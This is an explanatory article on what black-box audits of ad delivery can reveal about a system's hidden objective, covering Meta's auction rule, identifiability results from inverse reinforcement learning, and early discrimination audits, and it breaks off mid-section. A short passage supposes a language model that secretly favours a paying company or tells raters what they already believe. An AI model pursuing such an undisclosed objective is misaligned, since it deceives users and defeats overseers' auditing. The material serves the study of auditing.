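# Inferring a Hidden Objective from Group Disparities: What Black-Box Ad-Delivery Audits Can and Cannot Reveal about AI Systems

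## How ad delivery works and what an audit can claim

In an ad-delivery audit, outsiders buy advertisements on a platform such as Facebook, aim them at a broad audience, and then check who the platform showed them to. Auditors usually find a group-level disparity, a difference in what demographic groups receive, which they see as totals or percentages rather than person by person. They generally also want to know the platform's objective, which is the quantity its engineers built or trained the system to maximize. People want to know the same about AI models whose developers do not disclose, or do not know, what the models learned to pursue in training.

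BusinessLIVE's *Facebook targets ads along gender lines, Global Witness asserts* (2021) reported on a test in which the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to run ads for real job vacancies. According to HRreview, the group asked Facebook only to show the ads to adults in the UK and did not specify a gender. Men made up 96% of the audience for the mechanic ad and 75% for the pilot ad. Women made up 95% of the audience for the nursery nurse ad and 77% for the psychologist ad.

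Global Witness blamed the "pursuit of clicks", while a Facebook spokesperson replied that the system tries to serve people the ads "they will be most interested in". Clicks and interest are different quantities, since people sometimes click by accident or out of irritation. The four percentages fit both accounts equally well, so they cannot show which of the two Facebook was optimising.

### Creating an ad and delivering it

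*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) divides the work of an advertising platform into two phases. During ad creation, the advertiser supplies the text, pictures and link, chooses an audience, and says how much it will pay. During ad delivery, the platform then chooses which people in that audience see the ad.

Discrimination can enter in either phase, but only in delivery is its cause hard to trace. Global Witness also submitted job ads that deliberately excluded women or people over 55. Facebook approved them, and the group withdrew them before publication. The cause of that exclusion is in the advertiser's settings, so no statistics are needed to find it. The mechanic ad had no such setting, and whatever sent it to men happened after Global Witness had finished making choices.

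### One auction, step by step

Delivery consists of a very large number of small auctions. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a paper by employees of Facebook's parent company, describes how one of them runs. A person scrolls through the app and approaches a spot where an ad will appear. The system gathers the ads whose chosen audience includes that person. For each ad it then needs three numbers:

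- the advertiser's bid, which is how much the advertiser will pay for the action it wants, such as a click;
- the estimated action rate, which is the platform's prediction of how likely this particular person is to take that action;
- an ad quality score, which machine-learning models produce from signals such as how often people hide the ad and whether its language looks sensationalised.

The Meta paper explains in words that the auction multiplies the bid by the estimated action rate and takes quality into account. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the full rule:

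total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The ad with the highest total value appears on the screen. Each showing is called an impression. If the person clicks on the ad or hides it, that response becomes data for later predictions.

Suppose, for example, that a garage bids $1.00 per click on an ad for a mechanic vacancy, and a phone company bids $2.00 per click on an ad for a new handset. Each ad has a quality score worth half a cent. The platform predicts that one user, Tom, is three times as likely as another, Anna, to click on the vacancy ad.

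| Person | Ad | Bid | Estimated action rate | Quality score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | Mechanic job | $1.00 | 3% | $0.005 | $0.035 |
| Tom | Phone | $2.00 | 1% | $0.005 | $0.025 |
| Anna | Mechanic job | $1.00 | 1% | $0.005 | $0.015 |
| Anna | Phone | $2.00 | 1% | $0.005 | $0.025 |

Tom sees the job ad and Anna sees the phone ad. The garage wins the auction for Tom with half its rival's bid because a 3% chance of a one-dollar click is worth more than a 1% chance of a two-dollar click. If the prediction model gives most men a rate close to Tom's and most women a rate close to Anna's, then over thousands of auctions the job ad will be shown mostly to men, even though the formula has no term for gender.

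Delivery can be uneven even when predictions are equal. If Tom and Anna have the same estimated action rate for the vacancy, but other advertisers pay more to reach women than men, the garage again reaches mostly men. Meta lists "competitive dynamics", along with differences in people's interests and in their activity on the platform, as reasons why delivery can be uneven under neutral targeting. It adds that a model might be wrong about a group and over- or under-deliver ads as a result.

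The published rule is also not quite complete. Platforms sometimes disregard a bid from an advertiser whose ad the same person has just seen, and they may spread a budget over time, which changes the auctions an ad enters. Ali and colleagues note that the platforms do not document these mechanisms well. According to a help page from Instagram, which Meta owns, Meta may make adjustments that affect auction outcomes and prices. One known adjustment, which later audits tested, changes bids on housing, employment and credit ads to bring their audiences closer to the eligible population. The *Initial Complaint (Meta Scam Advertisements)* (2026) alleges another: that since 2024 Meta has charged advertisers it suspects of fraud a "penalty bid". If the allegation is true, some bids in the formula are not the bids that advertisers made.

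### What the advertiser can see

Very little of the auction is visible from outside. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and that the advertiser sees none of them. An advertiser normally sets a budget, and the platform bids on its behalf, person by person, without reporting the individual bids or costs. The advertiser can also set a maximum, but according to Meta's *Bidding overview* for developers, the system combines this amount with the bidding strategy and the probability of a result to calculate an "effective bid". The advertiser therefore knows its maximum but not the bid used in any one auction.

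The auditor does know its own ad, audience, budget and running time. Afterwards it gets a report, which on Facebook can break down the people reached by gender but not by race, so Ali and colleagues had to devise their own method for estimating an audience's racial make-up. The report covers only the auctions the ad won, and it omits the rival ads and the people for whom the ad competed and lost.

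### Four things called "the objective"

Arguments about what a platform optimises often go wrong because "objective" has at least four meanings in this business.

The most visible objective is the one an advertiser picks from a menu. When Ali and colleagues ran their tests, an advertiser on Facebook could choose "Awareness" (as many views as possible), "Consideration" (clicks and other engagement) or "Conversion" (sales). Meta's developer page, updated in June 2026, separates a campaign's "objective" from its "optimization goal", which determines who gets the ad. In one of the page's examples, an advertiser sets the objective to app installs and the optimization goal to reach, and the system then looks for unique viewers rather than likely installers. The setting called "objective" is therefore not always the one that steers delivery. The menu is still useful to an auditor because it is one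 of the few parts of the optimiser that an outsider can deliberately change.

The system contains prediction models, each with a training target. Engineers train a model that supplies the estimated action rate to predict what people will do, using records of what people did. Predicting clicks is different from maximising them, because a model that correctly predicts that nobody will click on an ad still meets its training target.

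Meta then ranks the ads by total value, using the click predictions to pick a winner. It describes the rule's purpose as delivering the most total value "for both people and the advertisers".

The company designs all of this to serve a business aim, such as raising revenue this quarter or keeping users for the next ten years. The formula narrows down what that aim could be but doesn't identify it. Bid times estimated action rate is roughly what the platform could expect to earn from an impression if the advertiser paid its full bid for each action, so that part looks like a measure of revenue. Because of the quality score, an ad that would earn less sometimes wins the slot. A company might accept that loss because it cares about its users or because annoyed users leave and stop seeing ads, and the formula would be the same in both cases.

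From here on, "objective" without a qualifier means the quantity that engineers built or trained the system as a whole to increase. For Meta's auction, this is total value. The optimiser is the part of the system that chooses outputs to increase that quantity. Because Meta has published the outline of its auction rule, auditors can partly check what they infer from outside, which is rarely possible.

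### Five levels of claim

An auditor holding the mechanic result could make any of five claims, and they need different evidence.

1. A disparity exists. Men were 96% of the people who saw the mechanic ad. The delivery report and some idea of who uses Facebook are enough to establish this; Global Witness put women at over 40% of users.
2. The system causes it. The advertiser did not choose men, so the platform's delivery must have. The standard evidence is a set of paired ads: two ads that run at the same time to the same audience and differ in one respect. In the experiments by Ali and colleagues, ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and ads for supermarket cashiers one that was 85% female, with identical targeting.
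3. A given signal carries it. The skew might travel through the ad's picture, for instance, or through the price of reaching women. To show this an auditor has to change that one input and hold the rest fixed, as the first Facebook experiments did with budgets and images.
4. The objective is X. "Facebook maximises clicks" is a claim of this kind, and so is "Facebook shows people what interests them". An auditor must find data that fit one of these hypotheses and not the others. Until then the objective is unidentified.
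5. Someone intended the result. An example would be that a manager at Facebook wanted women not to see mechanic jobs. This is a claim about a person's mind, and the natural evidence is memos, emails and testimony.

The following sections sort the evidence by these levels, which run roughly from easiest to hardest to show from outside. An investigator can establish them in any order. A leaked memo could prove intent while the signal remained unclear, and Meta's published formula reveals a good deal about the objective even without any measurement of disparities. The common mistake is to treat solid evidence that the system causes a skew as though it also established the objective or the intent.

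Global Witness's result is roughly at the second level. If the mechanic and nursery nurse ads had equal budgets and running times, the gap between them is a delivery skew in the strict sense. The audience for the mechanic ad was 96% men, compared with at most 5% for the nursery nurse ad. A gap that large is hard to explain by which users happened to be online. But it does not distinguish the effect of the platform's predictions from that of competing advertisers' bids, let alone predictions of clicks from predictions of interest.

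### Working from outside

All these tests are black-box audits, in which the auditor uses only the inputs and outputs available to an ordinary user or customer, with no access to code, model weights or internal data. Imana and colleagues consider this a strength because anyone with an advertising account can reproduce or extend the work. Such audits are also affordable by research standards; Ali and colleagues spent a little over $8,500 on dozens of campaigns.

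An auditor learns only how the platform treated the auditor's own ads, and Ali and colleagues say they cannot tell how housing or employment ads in general reach people. Even an official reviewer may not see much more. The consulting firm Guidehouse, which reviews Meta's compliance with a 2022 settlement over housing ads, explains in its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) that it had only aggregated data for each ad. To test the steps that depend on individual users, it created a million synthetic users.

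### Skew and unlawful discrimination

An audit can measure a delivery skew, but whether that skew is unlawful discrimination is a legal question that depends on what the ad offers, where it runs, and what justification the platform can give. Ali and colleagues found that bodybuilding ads could reach an audience over 80% male, a large skew, but US anti-discrimination law has little bearing on ads of this kind. It applies more directly to ads for jobs, housing and credit, though even there the researchers wrote only that skewed delivery "might" violate the law.

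US law distinguishes two routes to liability for discrimination. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, Brody (2025), who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination and disparate impact as an unjustified disparity from a policy that is neutral on its face. Only disparate treatment requires a claim at the fifth level. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges both, claiming that Meta steers ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users and ads for public universities towards white users. In July 2025 the judge let the case go ahead. A court at that stage accepts the plaintiff's allegations as true (Superior Court of the District of Columbia, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*), so the ruling is not a finding that Meta discriminated. The 2022 housing settlement, in which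 Meta denied liability, is not such a finding either.

According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights concluded in February 2025 that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender in showing job ads to Dutch users. Global Witness's test ads had created a presumption of discrimination, and Meta failed to rebut it. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, adds that the institute thought Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm. The institute did not need to work out what the algorithm maximises to reach this finding. It is sensible for a legal body to be able to hold a company responsible for a disparity without identifying the objective behind it, but this means that a successful complaint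 is weak evidence about the objective.

### Hidden objectives in language models

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, produces text rather than running an auction. A hidden objective in such a model would be some quantity that its answers tend to increase and that users have not been told about. For example, a shopping assistant might favour the products of a company that pays its developer. In that case the developer knows the objective and does not disclose it, as an advertising platform might.

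The developer may not know the model's objective either. Meta's engineers wrote the rule that ranks ads, but nobody writes a rule for what a language model will pursue. The developer chooses training data and a way of scoring answers, often the approval of human raters, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numerical weights to raise the scores. Different tendencies can earn the same score. A model that gives true answers and a model that gives whatever answer the rater already believes will score the same when the rater is right and differ only when the rater is wrong. The developer knows which answers scored well, but has to find out by other means which of the two models training produced. It may have produced neither. A trained model could be a collection of habits that do not serve any single objective, and an auditor who assumes one exists may name an objective the model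 does not have.

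## Why different objectives can produce the same disparity

The share of men in an ad's audience is a single number, but an objective can depend on everything the platform knows about thousands of people, what rival advertisers will pay to reach them, and what those people might do next month. Many objectives therefore lead to the same share, as a few invented examples will show.

### Three optimisers, one result

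Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women are online, and an advertiser has $10 to spend on a job ad that nobody sees more than once. The advertiser could run the ad on any of three platforms.

Optimiser A maximises clicks. Every impression costs 1 cent, so $10 buys 1,000 impressions. A gives one to each of the 1,000 people with the highest predicted click rate, 600 men and 400 women. Everyone else shares a single lower rate.

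Optimiser B maximises impressions, regardless of clicks. On its platform, 600 men and 400 women cost 1 cent each to reach, and everyone else costs 2 cents because other advertisers compete harder for them. B buys the 1,000 cheap impressions.

Optimiser C keeps to a fixed quota of 60 men for every 40 women and picks at random within each gender. Every impression costs 1 cent.

All three reach 600 men and 400 women. A's audience would probably click more than C's, but an auditor can't learn much from that without knowing how often people normally click on this ad.

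A and B differ in their prices as well as their objectives. If every impression on B's platform cost 1 cent, B would buy 1,000 at random and reach about 50% men. So the same objective can produce different disparities when prices differ. The auditor is always testing an objective together with a guess about prices and predictions, neither of which appears in the advertiser's report.

### Changing the ad and the budget

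The auditor can still change one input at a time. Suppose that with a new image, the 1,000 people most likely to click are 400 men and 600 women, instead of the reverse. The share of men in A's audience falls to 40%. It stays at 60% for B and C because neither uses click predictions.

Next the auditor goes back to the old image and doubles the budget to $20. A reaches the same 1,000 people first, then picks another 1,000 at random from the remaining 4,400 men and 4,600 women, who are all equally unlikely to click. About 489 of the second 1,000 are men. B also starts with its original 1,000, but its second $10 buys only 500 impressions at 2 cents each, about 244 of them to men. C doubles its quotas for both men and women.

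A fourth platform, Optimiser D, maximises job applications. Everyone who clicks on the ad has the same one-in-ten chance of applying, so the people most likely to apply are also the people most likely to click. D's results match A's in the first run, with the new image and with the larger budget, and repeating those tests even a thousand times would not distinguish them.

To do that, the auditor needs an ad that people click on without going on to apply. Say the advertiser adds a photograph of a sports car. The 1,000 people most likely to click are still 600 men and 400 women, but most of the men only want to look at the car, so the 1,000 people most likely to apply are 300 men and 700 women.

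| Optimiser | First run, $10 | Reversed image, $10 | Original image, $20 | Sports-car ad, $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clicks | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | (600 + 489) / 2,000 = 54% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| B: impressions | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | (600 + 244) / 1,500 = 56% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
| C: 60:40 quota | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 1,200 / 2,000 = 60% | 600 / 1,000 = 60% |
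| D: applications | 600 / 1,000 = 60% | 400 / 1,000 = 40% | (600 + 489) / 2,000 = 54% | 300 / 1,000 = 30% |

The new image separates A from B and C, and the larger budget separates B from C. With the larger budget, the share of men alone is a poor way to tell A from B. Random variation in delivery moves each figure by about three-quarters of a percentage point, so an auditor with only one such run would guess wrong about one time in ten. The number of people reached, 2,000 against 1,500, clearly distinguishes A from B.

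A different weakness of the sports-car test is that nobody would think to run it without first suspecting D. An experiment can eliminate the rival optimisers on the auditor's list, but it cannot rule out an optimiser E that nobody has imagined.

### What a group share leaves out

D's scores are A's scores divided by ten, so the order stays the same. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as taking the square root or the logarithm, also preserves the order. If every impression costs the same and the optimiser works down the list from the top, it picks the same people whichever set of scores it uses. Even a complete list of who saw the ad would therefore reveal only the ranking.

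Unequal prices weaken this result. Suppose 2 cents buys either one person with a 5% click rate or two people with 2% each. An optimiser that maximises clicks chooses the one person, since 0.05 is more than 0.04. One that maximises the sum of the square roots of the click rates chooses the pair, which scores 0.28 against 0.22. Such choices reveal something about the size of the scores as well as their order, but only to an auditor who knows the prices.

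Most auditors see only each group's share of an ad's audience, not the list of people in it. The number of different audiences that contain exactly 600 of the 5,000 men and 400 of the 5,000 women is about 1,400 digits long. For each of those audiences, some scoring function ranks exactly those people highest. One group share therefore can't identify the function, and adding shares by age or region rules out some candidates but still leaves a great many.

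An equal share also doesn't prove that the objective ignores gender. Optimiser C with a 50:50 quota and optimiser B with uniform prices both reach an audience that is about 50% men, but only C uses gender, and it does so in every decision.

### Fair advertisers in an unfair auction

In the examples so far, a single optimiser produced each platform's result, but in a real auction the skew may not be attributable to any single participant. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) studies what happens when several decision rules, each fair when used alone, compete for the same person. It uses the standard of individual fairness, which requires that the difference between any two people's chances of a given outcome be no larger than the distance between them. The distance measures how much they differ for the task in question. Two equally qualified people have distance zero for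 a job ad, so they must have the same chance of seeing it.

Take Tom and Anna, who are equally qualified for a job. The job advertiser bids for each of them 80% of the time, which is fair. A household-goods advertiser bids for Anna 50% of the time and for Tom 10%, which is also fair if they differ that much as customers. When both advertisers bid, household goods pays more and wins. The job ad then gets through only when the other advertiser stays out:

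- Anna: (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 40%
- Tom: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 72%

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial distances, and any rule for choosing between competing ads, there are decision rules that are each fair on their own but unfair when combined. This proves only that such rules exist, so it doesn't imply that every auction is unfair. But they expect the problem to be common in practice and cite field studies of advertising in support.

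An auditor looking for the objective behind the gap between Tom and Anna would find that none of the parties aims to show jobs to men. The job advertiser has no preference between Tom and Anna, the shop is looking for customers, and the platform takes the higher bid.

A simple fix is to pick the type of ad at random first and then let only that advertiser decide whether to show its ad. If both types were equally likely to be picked, Anna and Tom would each see the job ad 40% of the time. But more slots would stay empty. Anna's chance of seeing any ad would fall from 90% to 65%, and Tom's from 82% to 45%. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) describes a harsher trade-off. When users attract different amounts of competition, no mechanism can be fair within every category of ad and also do well on overall welfare. In some constructed cases, the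 fair allocation is worse for every user than an unfair one. A platform may therefore leave a disparity in place to avoid these losses, so its inaction is weak evidence that it wanted the disparity.

A group's composition can also hide a disparity behind equal totals. Dwork and Ilvento describe a job advertiser that notices it is reaching too few women and raises its bids for them. Suppose 500 men and 500 women are qualified, but 200 of the women are new mothers, for whom a household-goods company always outbids everyone else. At first the job ad reaches 60% of the people still available, which is 300 men and 180 women. The advertiser then raises its bids for women until it reaches all 300 who are not new mothers. The ad now reaches equal numbers of men and women, but none of the new mothers has seen it. The advertiser could not easily find this out, because data on parental status are often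 missing from employment datasets or illegal to collect. An auditor who checked only gender would find parity, even though the bidding rule that produced it uses gender explicitly.

### Average rates and hidden thresholds

Suppose the auditor could also see the results of the platform's choices, such as how often the men and women who saw the ad clicked on it. A higher click rate among the women would not by itself show that the platform had held women to a higher standard and shown the ad only to those most likely to click.

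The economist Gary Becker proposed this reasoning, now called the outcome test, to detect discrimination in lending. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe minority applicants. The test was meant to improve on the older benchmark test, which compares how often each group receives a favourable decision. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) notes that people who use benchmark tests generally assume they have data on every relevant difference between the groups.

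*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the outcome test can go wrong. In a hypothetical example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and police can tell which drivers have the higher chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, so searches of white drivers succeed 75% of the time and searches of black drivers 50%. Under the outcome test, the lower success rate suggests that police search black drivers on weaker suspicion, but the threshold is the same for everyone. This problem is called infra-marginality because the success rate averages over everyone above the threshold, including many far above it, while only people at the margin would reveal where the threshold lies.

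A second example from Simoiu and colleagues is worse for auditors, because the true discrimination changes direction while all the observed rates stay the same.

| | Red drivers | Blue drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers searched | 71% | 64% |
| Searches that find contraband | 39% | 44% |
| Search threshold, first case | 30% | 35% |
| Search threshold, second case | 30% | 25% |

In the first case, police search red drivers on weaker suspicion, and both tests correctly indicate discrimination against red drivers. In the second, police search blue drivers on weaker suspicion, but blue drivers' risks are more spread out, so police can more easily tell the innocent from the guilty. This lowers the search rate for blue drivers and raises the success rate of those searches, so both tests wrongly indicate discrimination against red drivers.

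To apply the same numbers to ads, suppose a platform shows a job ad to everyone whose click rate is at least 2%. If each man's rate is either 0.5% or 3% and each woman's is either 0.5% or 5%, the women who see the ad will click more often than the men who see it, even though the platform applies the same threshold to everyone. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), which concerns LinkedIn, argues that an average outcome in hiring likewise depends on both the employer's standard and the distribution of qualifications, which the auditor doesn't see.

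Simoiu and colleagues also tried to recover the thresholds, using 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. For each combination of department and race, they had two observed rates, searches and hits, but three unknowns: the threshold and two numbers describing the spread of risk. With four racial groups, they had 800 observed rates and 1,200 unknowns. They reduced the unknowns to 606 by assuming that each risk distribution has a particular mathematical form and that its shape is the sum of a race effect and a department effect. The estimated thresholds were 15% for white drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers.

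In Raleigh, this reversed the conclusion. Police there searched black drivers twice as often as white drivers (4% against 2%) and found contraband on them more often (16% against 13%), so the outcome test suggested discrimination against white drivers. The model put the search threshold at 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, which suggests discrimination against black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues admit it is difficult to know which test better describes Raleigh, but they give reasons to trust theirs. One is that stops of black drivers were three times as likely as stops of white drivers to lead to a search prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband, which would explain why searches of black drivers found contraband more often.

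The added assumptions, together with differences between 100 departments, made the thresholds identifiable. An auditor of one advertising platform has no set of comparable departments and would need a substitute, such as many regions or many ads.

### Inferring a reward from complete behaviour

Better data would remove some of these problems. Ideally, an auditor could watch every decision the system made, for as long as necessary, instead of relying on totals and averages. Computer scientists have studied this case as inverse reinforcement learning.

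In reinforcement learning, an agent moves through a series of situations, called states. In each state it takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest expected total of discounted rewards. The reward function is the objective. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy.

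Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the action the agent takes must lead to at least as much expected reward as any other action. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition, because no action can earn more than another. Besides this degenerate solution, there are usually infinitely many others.

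A common response is to add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes one that Ng and Russell suggested. It selects the reward under which the observed action beats its nearest alternative by the widest margin, with a penalty that pushes most rewards towards zero. This produces an answer, but the rewards it rejects fit the data equally well.

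Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, had already found a large family of rewards that no behaviour can tell apart. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to the reward for each move the change in potential:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The potentials cancel along any path, except the one at the starting point, which the agent can't change. Every path from a given start gains or loses the same amount, so the potentials don't change which path is best.

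For example, suppose a system gets 10 points when a person applies for a job and nothing otherwise. If we assign the state "has clicked" a potential of 4 and every other state zero, and ignore discounting, the new reward function gives 4 points for a click, gives 6 more if the person then applies, and takes 4 away if the person leaves. Someone who clicks and applies is still worth 10 in total, and someone who clicks and leaves is still worth nothing. The new function rewards clicks and the old one doesn't, but they produce identical behaviour, so a dispute over which is the "real" objective is only about when the points are awarded. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, apart from rescaling, potential-based changes like this one are the only changes guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour in every environment.

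In one fixed environment, many more changes to the reward function leave behaviour the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues these changes for several kinds of data, assuming an infinite amount of each. It groups reward functions that generate the same data, so the data can identify the group that contains the true reward but never which member it is. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Someone who wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same environment can use any reward that has the same optimal policies.

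An objective that fits all the old data may badly mispredict behaviour in a new environment. Suppose that half the people who click on an ad apply. One system earns 10 points for each clicker who applies and none for each who doesn't, and another earns the reverse. Both average 5 points per click, so they behave identically. But if nine in ten clickers apply for a new ad, the first system averages 9 points per click and the second averages 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, wherever the odds of what follows an action differ in the new environment, one can choose any values and find a reward that implies them there and still fits all the old data. Their proof assumes that the reward depends on what happens after an action, as it does here, and not on the action alone.

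Mistakes can also be informative. A judge who always picks the better of two options reveals only their order. If the judge errs more often when the options are close, the error rates over enough comparisons also show how far apart the options are. This inference depends heavily on the errors following the assumed pattern.

### When the system may be bad at its job

All of this assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently or errs in a known way. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all of the agent's biases and limitations. Only the behaviour is observable. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always choose a planner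 that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward.

The natural reply is that such a planner is absurd and that one should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and they find that it does not help. Three absurd explanations of any behaviour are about as short as an explanation can be:

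- the agent has no reward and just follows its policy;
- the agent gets a reward for doing exactly what it does, and maximises it;
- the agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what it does, and maximises the penalty.

For every sensible explanation, there is also one of almost the same length in which the agent has the opposite reward and is perfectly bad at pursuing it, because the program needs only two extra minus signs. These results assume a reasonable programming language, and nobody knows how to define "reasonable" exactly. The further claim that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones is a conjecture, supported mainly by how complicated human biases are.

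People infer each other's wishes all the time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share assumptions about which goals and mistakes are reasonable, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

A more ordinary version of the problem affects the sports-car test. Suppose D maximises applications but predicts them badly, using clicks as a stand-in. It would then show the sports-car ad to an audience that is 60% men, just as A does, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that D maximises clicks. This could easily happen, as Meta acknowledges that a model may be wrong about a group. But for an engineered system, documents can supply some of the missing assumptions. For example, an auction that ranks ads by a published formula is unlikely to be designed to minimise that formula's value.

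*Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two difficulties in inferring a reward from behaviour. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and the observer lacks a model of how the reward leads to behaviour. Anyone who infers a language model's utilities from its choices faces both difficulties.

### What varied environments can recover

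If the agent is competent, watching it in several environments helps a great deal in identifying its reward. Amin and Singh first note that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, changes only the units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are therefore equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. No experiment can distinguish equivalent rewards, but the difference doesn't matter. Experiments also cannot rule out a reward that is constant everywhere. Any other ambiguity remains because the experiment was not informative enough, and new experiments can reduce it.

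In their illustration, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. In the original maze, this could mean that only x carries a reward, or that another square, y, carries a smaller one and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path. By moving the walls, the experimenter can discover that y is rewarding, and then that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which is evidence of their relative value.

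An experimenter with unlimited power over the environment could recover the whole reward function, except for its units, to any chosen precision. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. The experimenter then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. Because each round halves the uncertainty and tests many states at once, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh call such power unrealistic. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the experimenter could only place walls, the best single-maze method still got the reward of at least one square wrong by more than 5 on average, on a scale where the largest reward was 10.

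Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, get by with two environments. Their agent chooses better actions more often but every action sometimes, in a pattern governed by a known number λ, so its choices reveal how much better one action is than another. Even so, one environment is not enough. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) the probability that the action leads to state s′. Then for any function v whatever, the reward

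f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′, produces exactly the observed behaviour. The function v gives the total future value of being in each state, and the behaviour puts no limit on it. Counting shows why. With 3 states and 4 actions there are 12 rewards to find. The probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only 3 independent numbers per state, or 9 in all. Three unknowns are left over, one per state.

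Cao and colleagues explain that immediate reward and the value of future states cannot be separated using the data. Meta's motive for using a quality score is ambiguous in the same way. It could be concern for users now or fear of losing their revenue later.

Suppose the auditor also sees an agent with the same reward in a second environment, where actions have different consequences or future rewards are discounted differently. That gives 12 equations for 6 unknown state values (3 per environment). If the environments differ enough, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of potentials: identification fails if one choice of potentials in the first environment and another in the second would change the reward in the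 same way. If the environments are nearly alike, the equations are nearly redundant, and small errors in the measured policies cause large errors in the inferred reward.

### Which of these conditions an ad audit meets

Auditors come closest to meeting the condition that the reward stays the same from one experiment to the next. Platforms retrain their prediction models on users' responses, so the optimiser may differ between two ads that run a month apart. Running paired ads at the same time largely avoids this problem.

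Auditors also have some control over the environment. They can change their own ads' images, budgets, audiences and optimisation goals. They can't change what rivals bid or how much the company values future reward, and changing the latter is one of the two kinds of variation that would separate immediate from future reward. Even if auditors tried every ad and budget, several objectives might still fit the results.

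The competence condition is partly met. Software that sorts ads by a score comes much closer to maximising exactly than a person does, but the score depends on predictions of unknown accuracy.

Ad-delivery audits fail two of the theorems' conditions outright. The theorems require the full policy, meaning the probability of every action in every state, but auditors receive only group totals for their own ads. The two-environment result also requires the transition probabilities. These depend on who will be online, what those people will do next and what competitors will pay, which auditors do not know.

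Auditors usually just want to know which of a few named objectives is wrong, though, and that is easier than recovering an entire reward function. They need only an experiment in which the candidate objectives would produce different results. If a new image moves an audience from 60% men to 40%, the auditor can conclude, without knowing any prices, that neither the pure impression-buyer B nor the fixed quota C is the whole explanation. Clicks and applications both remain possible objectives.

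## Early audits that found disparities without finding the cause

Three well-known audits from the 2010s each found a clear disparity in who saw which ads, but none could establish its cause with certainty. The auditors controlled a different part of the process in each audit.

### Names and arrest records

Latanya Sweeney of Harvard University searched for her own name and got an ad asking whether Latanya Sweeney had been arrested. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells access to public records, and its database had no arrest record under that name. A search for Jill Schneider brought up a neutral ad from the same company, even though its database listed an arrest record under that name.

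To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, took 63 first names that earlier researchers had linked to race using birth records. These included DeShawn and Darnell for Black babies and Jill and Emma for white babies. She collected the full names of 2,184 real people with those first names. Where she could find photographs, 88% of those with Black-identifying names were Black and 96% of those with white-identifying names were white. In September and October 2012 she searched each full name once on Google.com and once on Reuters.com, where Google also supplied the ads. She cleared the browser's cookies before each search.

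| Site | First names | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com | Black-identifying | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters.com | White-identifying | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google.com | Black-identifying | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google.com | White-identifying | 66 | 53 (80%) |

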